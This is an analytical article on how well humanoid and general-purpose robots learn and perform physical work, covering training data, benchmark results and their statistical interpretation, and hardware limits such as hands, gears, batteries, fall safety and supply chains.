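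Dyna's results are more encouraging, partly because its method can learn from video without any record of the hand's movements. The company kept its labelled data at 50,000 hours and added 50,000 hours of plain video, used only to train the model to predict what would happen next. According to gmagazine, the error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings got slightly worse. Plain video therefore seems to help a model transfer what it learned from human hands to robot arms, which is where handheld and human recordings are weak. The Chinese company JD also found that a real robot's scores kept rising as the training data grew from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours of human video, as topicqueue reports. Both companies tested their own models, but their results are independent and point in the same direction, which makes them more convincing than either would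 be alone.

Robots can also learn to handle objects in simulation, but simulated physics is not always accurate. In a newer test called GAUGE, also described by topicqueue, researchers compared three physics simulators with measurements of real objects in 14 kinds of task, and none was accurate in all of them. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape, so a robot could practise folding laundry in simulation for a very long time and still learn to do it wrongly.

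Learned world models might eventually do better, because they learn from video how objects move instead of relying on engineers' equations. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes one trained on 44,000 hours of human video. However, GAUGE also tested six video generators, and their motion often had the right general form but the wrong acceleration or transfer of momentum.

Tesla wants to get much of its data from the robots in its planned Optimus Academy. In October 2026, Musk told investors that Tesla first had to build 10,000 to 20,000 of these robots. Its other data sources include robots that watch its factory workers, demonstrations by a dedicated team, and online video. 易 adds that Musk himself says the AI still needs a lot of work.

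If 10,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would record 58.4 million hours a year and reach 876 million in 15 years. Twenty thousand robots would reach that total in half the time. Even the smaller fleet would pass Dyna's million hours in about a week, and its recordings would improve on human video by matching the robot's body exactly and showing what happens after the robot makes a mistake.

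The Academy's weakness is a lack of variety. Lin and colleagues found that new objects and places help much more than repetition in the same setting, and 10,000 robots in a few Tesla buildings would see fewer kitchens than a few hundred people wearing head cameras. The robots would be much better suited to learning a factory job that Tesla wants done thousands of times a day.

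## Can trained robots do unfamiliar work reliably?

A robot that folds one company's boxes perfectly may fail when the company switches to a different box. Claims about robot skill often fail to distinguish three abilities: repeating a practised task, doing a task the robot has no training data for, and working in a new body or a new place. Conventional factory robots have been good at repetition since the 1960s because engineers tightly control their surroundings. A general-purpose robot needs all three abilities, and must be reliable enough to work without a person standing by.

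Physical Intelligence's robots had a 52% success rate on the Robot Olympics chores, but they had training data for each chore. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that someone teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings. People can easily mistake the result for success at unfamiliar work because nobody expected robots to manage these chores so soon. It is good evidence that robots can learn a wide range of chores, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle a chore that nobody has demonstrated.

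### Practised tasks

The strongest results on practised tasks come from GEN-1, which Generalist released in April 2026. The company compared it with its predecessor GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
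| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is clean evidence for the learning claim, because the two versions of GEN-0 differed only in pretraining. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist gave GEN-1 more data and computing power but also added reinforcement learning, guidance from people and new ways of running the model. Generalist describes GEN-1 as a system rather than a single model. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

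GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Its pretraining contained no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and how to move the robot from that hour of data. Generalist says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data. If an hour is typically enough, a factory with 50 suitable jobs could record the data for all of them in little more than a working week.

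The robots also worked faster. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's early model π0 on identical boxes. These times exclude fetching the box. GEN-1 packs a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. According to Generalist, the model can work faster than the people who demonstrated a task, which a robot that only imitated them could not do.

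Generalist filmed long runs in which nobody had to step in. The robots sorted car parts for over an hour, folded 86 T-shirts, packed 100 phones, folded 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 robot vacuums and packed 1,800 blocks. They sometimes recovered from problems in ways that the company says were far outside the training data. When a robot knocked a washer out of position in its grip, it might put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. These examples don't show how often the robots recover. Generalist also warns that improvisation can be a liability. Its robots sometimes shake a bag to settle the contents, which works for a toy but could break a wine glass.

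The company also acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried didn't reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs would need a higher rate or more speed to be worth automating.

### What 99% means on a shift

If each task succeeds with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, then:

chance that *n* tasks in a row all succeed = *p*^*n*

At 99%, a ten-step job in which every step has to work succeeds about 90% of the time. A robot that does 500 separate tasks in a shift fails at five of them. How much that matters depends on how often a person has to intervene, so the last column of this table assumes that the robot starts a new task every 15.5 seconds, GEN-1's time for a phone:

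| Success rate | Ten in a row | Failures in 500 tasks | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 100 | 78 seconds |
| 90% | 35% | 50 | 2.6 minutes |
| 96% | 66% | 20 | 6.5 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 5 | 26 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.5 | 4.3 hours |

If each failure takes a person two minutes to sort out, one person could in theory look after about 13 robots that succeed 99% of the time, but couldn't keep up with even one that succeeds 80% of the time. On a fast job, a robot with an 80% success rate may therefore save no labour at all, and the last few percentage points of reliability matter a great deal.

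The formula underestimates the reliability of robots that notice their mistakes and try again, and overestimates it when failures come in batches, as they did when Physical Intelligence's robot received a shipment of boxes with bad perforations. A factory can plan for five failures spread over a shift, but fifty in a row would stop the line.

Long runs without a failure are impressive to watch, but they prove less than they seem to. If a robot's failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would make the observed run less than 5% likely, which gives:

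highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A run of 200 boxes without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. For 100 phones the limit is 3%, and for 86 T-shirts it is about 3.5%. These limits assume that the company didn't choose its best run. A robot with a true success rate of 99% gets through 200 boxes without a failure about 13% of the time, so a company that filmed ten attempts would probably have at least one perfect video. The run of 1,800 blocks is much more convincing, because a robot with a 99% success rate would have only about a one in 70 million chance of completing it. GEN-1 must therefore be considerably better than 99% at packing blocks, at least under the conditions of the test.

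### Unfamiliar tasks

In several tests, Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. Some were short, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 could often do these given only an instruction.

The training method helps explain this. During training, the software randomly left out some of the instructions, labels and target pictures that came with each recording, so the model learned to work with whatever information it got. The labels for speed and quality let the company train on clumsy recordings without making the robot clumsy. To test this, the researchers trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but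 extra recordings could make the robot worse if the labels were left out.

A second experiment tested whether more varied training data helps with new tasks. When the researchers removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 got much worse at several of the short unfamiliar tasks. It did significantly better when they removed a random fifth instead. Both versions had the same amount of data, so this is some of the best evidence that the variety of a robot's training data, and not just the amount, helps it do new things.

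A robot can also fail at a new task because it repeats what it learned in training. In π0.7's training data, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub. Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite, and π0.7 was much better than earlier models at putting the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. For this it needed pictures of the intended result from the separate image-generating model.

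Longer tasks were much harder. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did far better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train the higher-level model that chooses the next step. After that, the robot could do the job about as well without a coach as it had with one. The researchers did this for five tasks in all, without recording any new teleoperation.

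Coaching could make new jobs far cheaper to teach, since almost anyone can say "pick up the sweet potato", while steering two robot arms takes practice. But a coach can only combine movements the robot already knows, so explaining the steps won't help if a job needs a movement missing from the training data.

It is also unclear how new the air fryer was to the robot. After a long search, the researchers found two recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. They concede that they have too much data to say for certain which tasks are unseen, and argue that it makes little practical difference whether a robot invents a behaviour or recombines old ones. That is true for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but the difference matters a lot for forecasting. A robot that recombines old skills will do well on jobs that resemble its data and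 may fail completely on those that don't, and no one yet has a good way to measure the resemblance in advance.

On tasks in its training data, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time. On unseen tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, its success rate was between 60% and 80%. That is remarkable for work it hadn't been taught, and similar to the 59% that Generalist's later GEN-1.5 achieved after a single recording. But it is no better than the worst result in the table above, so for now a robot needs to practise a new job before it can work unsupervised.

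### New bodies and new places

The shirt-folding test with unfamiliar arms is the best evidence that skills can move between different robots. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data with a small, light two-armed robot. The test used a pair of industrial UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. On the small robot, operators usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 came straight down on the cloth, which better suits their position over the table. Nobody had shown it that grasp for folding. It also changed its method for putting a shirt in a bag. The small robot holds the bag open with one arm and fills it with the other, but one large arm could reach in from above and do the whole job.

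For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the large arms to fold shirts. They had 375 hours of experience on average but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and each got three attempts without a warm-up. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7 in 80%. With credit for partly folded shirts, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%.

Thirty attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The operators' true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 63% to 91%, so either they or π0.7 may be clearly better. Most people would also improve by the tenth shirt, while π0.7 would stay at 80% until someone trained it further. Still, the test shows that a skill transferred to a very different robot body without any new recordings, which few roboticists would have taken for granted a few years ago.

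This makes the copying claim more plausible for mixed fleets, but running each copy takes expensive hardware. π0.7 and its higher-level model need one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Generating the pictures of the intended result, which clearly improved folding on the large arms, takes another four. Those four chips produce a set of pictures in 1.25 seconds, and each set lasts up to four seconds, so about three robots could share them. A company that copied the skill to thousands of robots would still need thousands of chips.

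New places seem easier than new bodies or tasks. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, and it followed a large majority of the instructions. But a customer needs the whole job finished, and a robot that follows each instruction correctly 90% of the time gets through a sequence of five only 59% of the time. Xiaomi's 75% success rate in unfamiliar rooms is for whole tasks, so it may be closer to what a household would notice.

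In the most prominent test in a real workplace, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into a sorted container, with a 96% success rate. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model had needed a few weeks of post-training and its performance dropped only slightly when it moved to the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

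That small drop is the most useful part of the result, because robots that work in a laboratory have often disappointed elsewhere. The 96% is hard to interpret because Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts it counted, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The robot would complete a container of ten about 96% of the time if the figure refers to whole containers, but only about 66% of the time if it refers to single brackets. Either way, Apollo 2 was doing a practised task in a new place, so the result doesn't show that it could walk to the next station and start a different job.

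Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. This is very fast progress, but a robot that succeeds at sweeping only about half the time still needs a person to finish the work.

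A robot's success rate can also vary widely between tasks that look almost the same. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It was running Gemini Robotics 2, released only four months earlier. Screwing in is probably harder because the robot must first line up the threads. With a different model of hand, Apollo picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts, from a table in 68% and from the floor in 46%. A buyer who saw only a video of the unscrewing would overestimate how reliably the robot does similar tasks.

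### Language models at the controls

In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models connected to robots began to do well at unfamiliar tasks. Developers gave the models access to the robots' cameras and let them write code and send commands. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic built these models mainly for work on computers, so almost any physical job is unfamiliar to them.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2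 Sol with 41.

Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and every model always succeeded at walking to a goal without disturbing packages. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. So the models did best at tasks where they had to work out an answer and then make simple movements, and worst at the household chores that many people want a robot for.

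The skill in this test consisted entirely of a folder of text and code that the model had written during practice, and each of the ten scored attempts started from a copy of it. Anyone could send the folder to every robot of the same type in seconds. People can also read its contents and correct them, unlike the adjusted parameters of a neural network. But the model wrote the files in a simulator, so they may not help a real G1, which can lose its grip and break plates.

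Tests on real robots suggest that the ability extends beyond simulation. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0 in which a two-armed robot tries each of 16 tasks 30 times while people mark every failed grasp and collision. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in the benchmark before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

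A language model's high score on a robot task may depend heavily on the software between the model and the motors. In a smaller test by the data company Toloka, reported in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts when it controlled a two-armed robot using camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements based on written descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. An earlier Anthropic study similarly found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

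Speed and price are the main weaknesses of using language models to control robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, says that the models pause between commands because they reason slowly and communicate over the internet, and that they may be less reliable than established robot software. It predicts that people will overcome both problems. In Toloka's test, each attempt cost about $5, so a shift of 500 tasks would cost about $2,500, far more than a warehouse worker earns in a day.

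Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after a year in which Playground had measured no progress. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

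On a broad range of tasks, models first trained on text and images currently beat the specialist models, which counts against Generalist's view that such training is a crutch. GEN-1, however, does a few practised jobs quickly and almost without error, which no language model has yet been shown to do. A combination seems likely, with a language model deciding what to do and a fast robot model doing it. π0.7 and Gemini Robotics already divide the work in much this way.

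Playground estimates that if the recent pace holds, the best system will reach 90% success on the hardest tasks in a major real-robot benchmark in less than a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. That is possible, but the estimate extrapolates from only three months of progress, and much of the improvement came from two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Its 80% threshold is low for unsupervised work.

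### Who picks the tasks

The 99% for GEN-1, the 80% for π0.7's shirts and the 96% for Gemini Robotics 2.5 all come from companies that built or used the models and chose the tasks. Such figures can mislead even if nobody cheated. A developer that tries twenty jobs and publishes the three best will report a high average even if the robot is mediocre at the other seventeen. Generalist's 99% is an average over three tasks, and the company says that other tasks fell short.

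A phone maker that wants its phones packed can ignore the tasks that GEN-1 is bad at, so a result on a well-chosen task is a good basis for a sale. It is weak evidence that robots can do physical work in general, because that claim also covers the jobs that nobody picked.

Fixed lists of tasks chosen by outsiders are better for this purpose, and they produce noticeably lower results: 41% on Ember-0 and 61% in Artificial Analysis's simulator. Part of the gap arises because these tests were harder. The language models got little or no practice, while GEN-1 had an hour of data per task. The outsiders aren't entirely disinterested, since XDOF, Playground and Toloka all do business with robot or AI developers, and a benchmark that shows dramatic progress attracts attention. But they have no obvious reason to favour one model over another, and they can't quietly drop the tasks on which a model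 fails. Developers can start to train for a published list, however, and XDOF already expects models to master Ember-0 before long.

Outside tests would also need far more repetitions to check the reliability that factories want. A perfect score in 30 attempts, the number Ember-0 allows for each task, shows only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Confirming a 99.9% success rate would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. XDOF's six robot stations can run 480 attempts a day, so they could complete that many for one task in just under a week.

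## Hands, motors, batteries and safety: what limits the machine

On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Musk listed three problems Tesla still had to solve before it could deliver Optimus to other companies (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). They were the AI, the electromechanical design, and reliability, which included making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. More training data won't do much to solve the last two. Musk has a strong incentive to play down such problems, so his account of them is fairly trustworthy.

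Humanoid robots used to have more hardware limits. In the summer of 2025, Tesla put off buying more parts after building nearly 1,000 robots, because joint motors overheated, transmissions wore out early and batteries ran down too fast, according to DIGITIMES. Problems with the hands also ended Tesla's plan to build 5,000 robots that year, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. Sherwood News' *Tesla’s mission-critical Optimus project is reportedly falling behind schedule* reported that many of the robots already built sat without hands or forearms.

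Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had started early production in Fremont by October 2026, and 易 writes that most of the electromechanical design was becoming stable. A Tesla engineer said the hand and some custom gears were still causing trouble. Nobody mentioned overheating or battery life, though that doesn't prove Tesla has solved those problems. According to Lambert, the robots Tesla was building in September weren't the version it plans to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

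### Hands

Tesla's third-generation hand has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the previous one, and the design uses 50 actuators, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)*. If the 50 serve two hands, each hand has 25 actuators for 22 degrees of freedom, and nearly every joint can probably move independently. McKinsey points out that in most robot hands many joints are coupled, as they are in the SoftHand.

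All those motors have to go somewhere. Suppose a fingertip presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, at a distance of 8 centimetres from the knuckle. The turning force, or torque, at the knuckle is then:

torque = 20 N × 0.08 m = 1.6 newton-metres

If a gear inside the hand supplies this torque through teeth 5 millimetres from the joint's axis, those teeth have to carry 320 newtons, sixteen times the force at the fingertip. These teeth are only about a millimetre high, and a knock can briefly multiply the load.

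The alternative is to copy human anatomy, with motors in the forearm that pull the fingers by cables, or tendons. A cable one centimetre from the axis needs a pull of only 160 newtons, and the forearm has room for a larger motor. The Mimic (2026) describes Tesla's third-generation hand as a design of this kind, with force sensors along the cables. The Mimic is a minor website, but its description would explain why the unfinished robots of 2025 lacked forearms as well as hands. But tendons stretch, rub and eventually fray. They can only pull, so every joint needs a spring or a second cable to move it back. Bending the wrist also changes the length of the cables' path, which the software has to correct for.

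Either design has to last for a great many movements. A robot that packed a phone every 15.5 seconds, as GEN-1 does, would close its hand about 930,000 times in 4,000 hours of work. Human skin wears away too, but it grows back. Musk told investors that a robot's fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still withstand constant wear, although they can't heal.

Having many motors makes this harder. If failures strike at random and any one of them puts the robot out of action, then:

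average time between breakdowns = average life of one actuator ÷ number of actuators

If a robot's hands have 50 actuators that each last 50,000 hours on average, one will fail about every 1,000 hours, or every six weeks of nonstop work. To average one failure every 4,000 hours, each actuator would have to last 200,000 hours. These figures assume that actuators fail at random, but parts that wear out gradually fail more often as they age, so a new hand may do better than this and an old one worse.

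McKinsey suggests making joints or whole limbs quick to replace. Breakdowns would then stop the robot only briefly, but the spares would add to its running costs. If a pair of hands cost $5,000 and lasted 1,000 hours, they would add $5 per hour of work.

Touch sensors suffer the most wear because they have to sit close to the surface. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979 that about 17,000 touch nerve fibres serve the palm side of a human hand, with roughly 240 per square centimetre at the fingertips. Some respond to steady pressure, some to stretching of the skin and others to vibration. Together they let a person notice that a glass is starting to slip and tighten their grip before it falls.

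Figure's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, but a robot also needs to sense where an object is pressing, in which direction, and whether it is sliding, as skin does. Some laboratory sensors use a tiny camera behind a soft pad to map the contact in finer detail than skin can. These sensors are bulky, and their pads wear out. Engineers have matched or beaten some of skin's abilities on a fingertip, but nobody has yet covered a whole working hand with sensors that have all of them and last for years.

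Tesla's answer is apparently to develop a disposable "sensing glove" that staff can swap quickly, instead of building touch sensors into the hand (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). This seems sensible, but a new glove never sits in exactly the same place as the old one, so the robot would probably have to recalibrate after every change.

The account of the glove, like most of the detail about Tesla's hands, comes from a single article in The Information that relies on unnamed sources. Several outlets repeated it, but that doesn't make it more certain. Tesla's statements in October confirmed the main points, that the hands are difficult and durability is unsolved.

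### Motors and gears

Electric motors work best when they spin fast, but a robot's joints have to turn slowly and with a lot of force. Gears trade one for the other:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × efficiency

A motor that produces 1.2 newton-metres at 3,000 turns a minute, with 100:1 gearing that is 80% efficient, gives 96 newton-metres at 30 turns a minute. That is just enough to hold 15 kilograms at arm's length (60 centimetres from the shoulder), which takes 88 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the arm. China's first national standards for humanoids recommend that a robot be able to move the same 15-kilogram load, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

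High gearing makes a joint hard to move from outside, because any push on it also has to spin up the motor. The motor's resistance to this grows with the square of the gear ratio, so at 100:1 the rotor is 10,000 times harder to get moving than it would be without gears. When such a robot stumbles or hits something, the joint barely gives way, so the gears and whatever it hit take the shock. Lower gearing makes the joint gentler, but the motor then has to produce more torque, which requires a bigger motor or more current.

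Many robots get their high ratios from a strain-wave gear, in which a thin steel cup with, say, 200 teeth around the outside sits in a rigid ring with 202. The motor turns an oval plug that presses the cup against the ring at two opposite points. After a full turn of the plug, the cup has moved only by the two-tooth difference, which gives a ratio of 100:1 in a very small space and with almost no play. But the cup flexes twice for every turn of the motor, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, and metal cracks if it flexes enough times. Ordinary planetary gears, in which small wheels circle a central one, are cheaper and tougher but have more play.

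Legs often need a strong push in a straight line, much as a muscle pulls. Some humanoids get it from a planetary roller screw, in which the motor turns a threaded shaft surrounded by threaded rollers, and the rollers drive a nut along the shaft. The force is:

force = 2π × torque × efficiency ÷ distance the nut moves per turn

If the screw is 80% efficient and moves the nut 5 millimetres per turn, a torque of 2 newton-metres makes the nut push with about 2,000 newtons, the weight of roughly 200 kilograms. Acting 5 centimetres from the knee's axis, that force produces a torque of 100 newton-metres at the knee. In the more common ball screw, small balls carry the load, each touching the thread at a point. Rollers spread the load over far more contacts, so a roller screw can better survive the shock of every footstep. The threads must match closely enough for every roller to carry a share of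 the load, which makes the screws slow and expensive to produce.

Heat limits the torque a motor can sustain. Torque rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times as much heat. When a robot holds a box motionless, it does no mechanical work, and all the electricity its arm motors use becomes heat. If 200 grams of copper windings take in 200 watts and no heat escapes, they get about 2.6°C hotter every second and gain 100°C in under 40 seconds. Motors therefore have a much lower torque rating for continuous work than for short bursts, and a demonstration video may show only what the motors can do in a burst.

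McKinsey concludes that robot actuators lag far behind muscle in force for their size, in how quickly they can change that force, and in fine control. Software can help a little by making a robot straighten its knees when it stands and rest its arms between lifts. TrendForce argues that better motion planning could ease the battery problem but that joint motors and transmissions would remain a fundamental bottleneck. Tesla's October list included custom gears but not overheating, which fits the claim about transmissions but not the one about motors. The motors may have improved more than the transmissions.

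### Batteries

Running time is a simple division. A battery that stores 2 kilowatt-hours and supplies an average of 500 watts lasts:

2,000 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts = 4 hours

What matters to a factory is how much of the day the robot works, and that also depends on how long it takes to get going again:

| After four hours of work | Charging power | Share of time working | Hours worked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
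| Charge for two hours | 1 kW | 67% | 16.0 |
| Charge for one hour | 2 kW | 80% | 19.2 |
| Charge for half an hour | 4 kW | 89% | 21.3 |
| Swap batteries in three minutes | – | 99% | 23.7 |

(Charging losses would raise the power slightly.)

Even slow charging lets the robot work for twice as long as an eight-hour shift. A factory with only one shift needn't lose any working time if it charges the robots during breaks, as McKinsey suggests. The choice between charging and swapping batteries matters more for heavy work. If the robot draws 1,000 watts, the battery lasts two hours, and with an hour's charging after each run the robot works only 67% of the time. With swapping, it would still work almost 98% of the time.

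Makers could also fit a bigger battery, but weight soon becomes a problem. At an assumed 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery weighs 10 kilograms, and a 4-kilowatt-hour battery, enough for eight hours, weighs 20. The latest Optimus weighs 57 kilograms, according to the Chinese financial site CFi, so 20 kilograms would be over a third of its weight. Carrying more weight also uses more power. McKinsey says that batteries with more energy are more likely to overheat, while safer chemistries store less.

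A robot that works around the clock wears out its batteries quickly because it needs about six charges a day. If a battery takes two hours to recharge, a fleet needs one spare for every two robots, and each battery is charged about four times a day, or almost 1,500 times a year. Many lithium batteries would lose a noticeable part of their capacity in that time. Replacing them is an ordinary running cost, like replacing tyres on a lorry, and won't decide whether humanoids spread. Software can help, since a robot that moved more economically and drew 400 watts would run for five hours per charge instead of four.

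### Why a balancing robot can't simply switch off

The emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm cuts the power and locks the brakes. The arm freezes in place, and its bolted base keeps it upright. The same stop could cause an accident on a humanoid, which stays standing only because its motors keep making small corrections. Without power, its knees buckle, and even with locked joints it topples if it was mid-step.

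The physics is that of a broom balanced on a palm. The further it leans, the faster it falls, on a timescale set by the height of its centre of mass:

√(0.9 m ÷ 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.3 seconds

A stiff robot's lean nearly triples about every 0.3 seconds as it falls, so one that starts one degree off balance leans by 30 degrees after about 1.2 seconds. The Chinese standards require a robot to update its posture estimate at least 200 times a second, or about 60 times every 0.3 seconds. That is plenty while everything works, but a robot whose computer crashes has almost no time to recover.

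The energy of the fall is easy to work out for a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up:

energy = 70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 620 joules

If a 70-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass falls 0.9 metres to the floor, it hits with about 620 joules, the same energy as a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 9 metres. In the same fall, the 57-kilogram Optimus would release about 500 joules and the 90-kilogram Atlas almost 800. The real figures are slightly lower because a fallen robot's centre of mass ends up a little above the floor.

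The Chinese standards suggest a speed limit of 0.5 metres a second for a humanoid near people, about half the speed of a strolling adult. At that speed, a 70-kilogram robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, so a collision is fairly harmless. But a fall releases 70 times as much energy, however slowly the robot was walking.

A safer emergency stop would have the robot kneel or sit down before it switched off. That takes a second or two, and the motors, battery and computer have to keep working during that time despite the fault that set off the stop. In practice, the robot needs spare sensors and a second, simpler computer that engineers can test thoroughly. McKinsey also recommends springy limbs and motors with limited force. A robot with a heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it stays upright with the power off.

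Safety standards for humanoids are late. The international rules for industrial robots, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, cover arms and robots that share a workspace with people, but not machines that can fall over. ISO 25785-1 is meant to add requirements for limiting the harm from falls and for predictable behaviour, but it was still in development when McKinsey wrote. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported a guide's finding that ISO had published none of the five planned texts it checked on the safety of humanoids and other legged robots.

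An international standard for legged robots came out around the same time, according to CCTV News (2026), but it covers how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's six national standards, in force from 1 April 2027, are also mostly about performance. One requires a robot to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for soft or fragile objects. An official who helped draft the standards describes such numbers as minimums. On a fast packing job, a robot with a 90% success rate would fail every few minutes.

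A lack of research isn't the main reason for the delay. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards. Despite the delay, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Companies may sell a machine in the EU without following a specific standard, but they must then make their own case that it is safe, which is slower and riskier than meeting a list of agreed requirements.

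Part of that case has to come from hours of operation. If no failures occur, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A company that wanted to show that its robots fall less than once in a million hours would therefore need three million hours without a fall. A fleet of 750 robots working 4,000 hours each behind fences could do that in a year. But if the company then sent all of them a new balance program overnight, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the three million hours still counted, so proving each new version safe may be expensive even though copying the software is cheap.

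### Parts that few factories make

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says its production depends on the weakest link in the supply chain, as 易 reports. Quality is as much of a problem as quantity. If one part in 10,000 were faulty, only about 37% of robots would have no faulty parts. To raise that to 99%, suppliers would have to cut faults to one part in a million. Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers had trouble maintaining quality at higher volumes and that parts arrived on the assembly line misaligned. Lin (2026), in *Humanoid robots near mass production as suppliers face precision, ramp-up test*, sees both quality and quantity as challenges for the whole industry.

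The hands again attract the most attention. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* that people still fit more than 100 screws and small components in each hand, though Tesla hasn't confirmed this. Even at 20,000 robots a week, the labour would be affordable. Forty thousand hands with 100 parts each means four million parts a week. At a generous minute per part, fitting them would take about 1,700 full-time workers, which is not many for a big factory. The fragile hands and misaligned parts are more worrying, because hiring more workers won't make a weak gear last longer.

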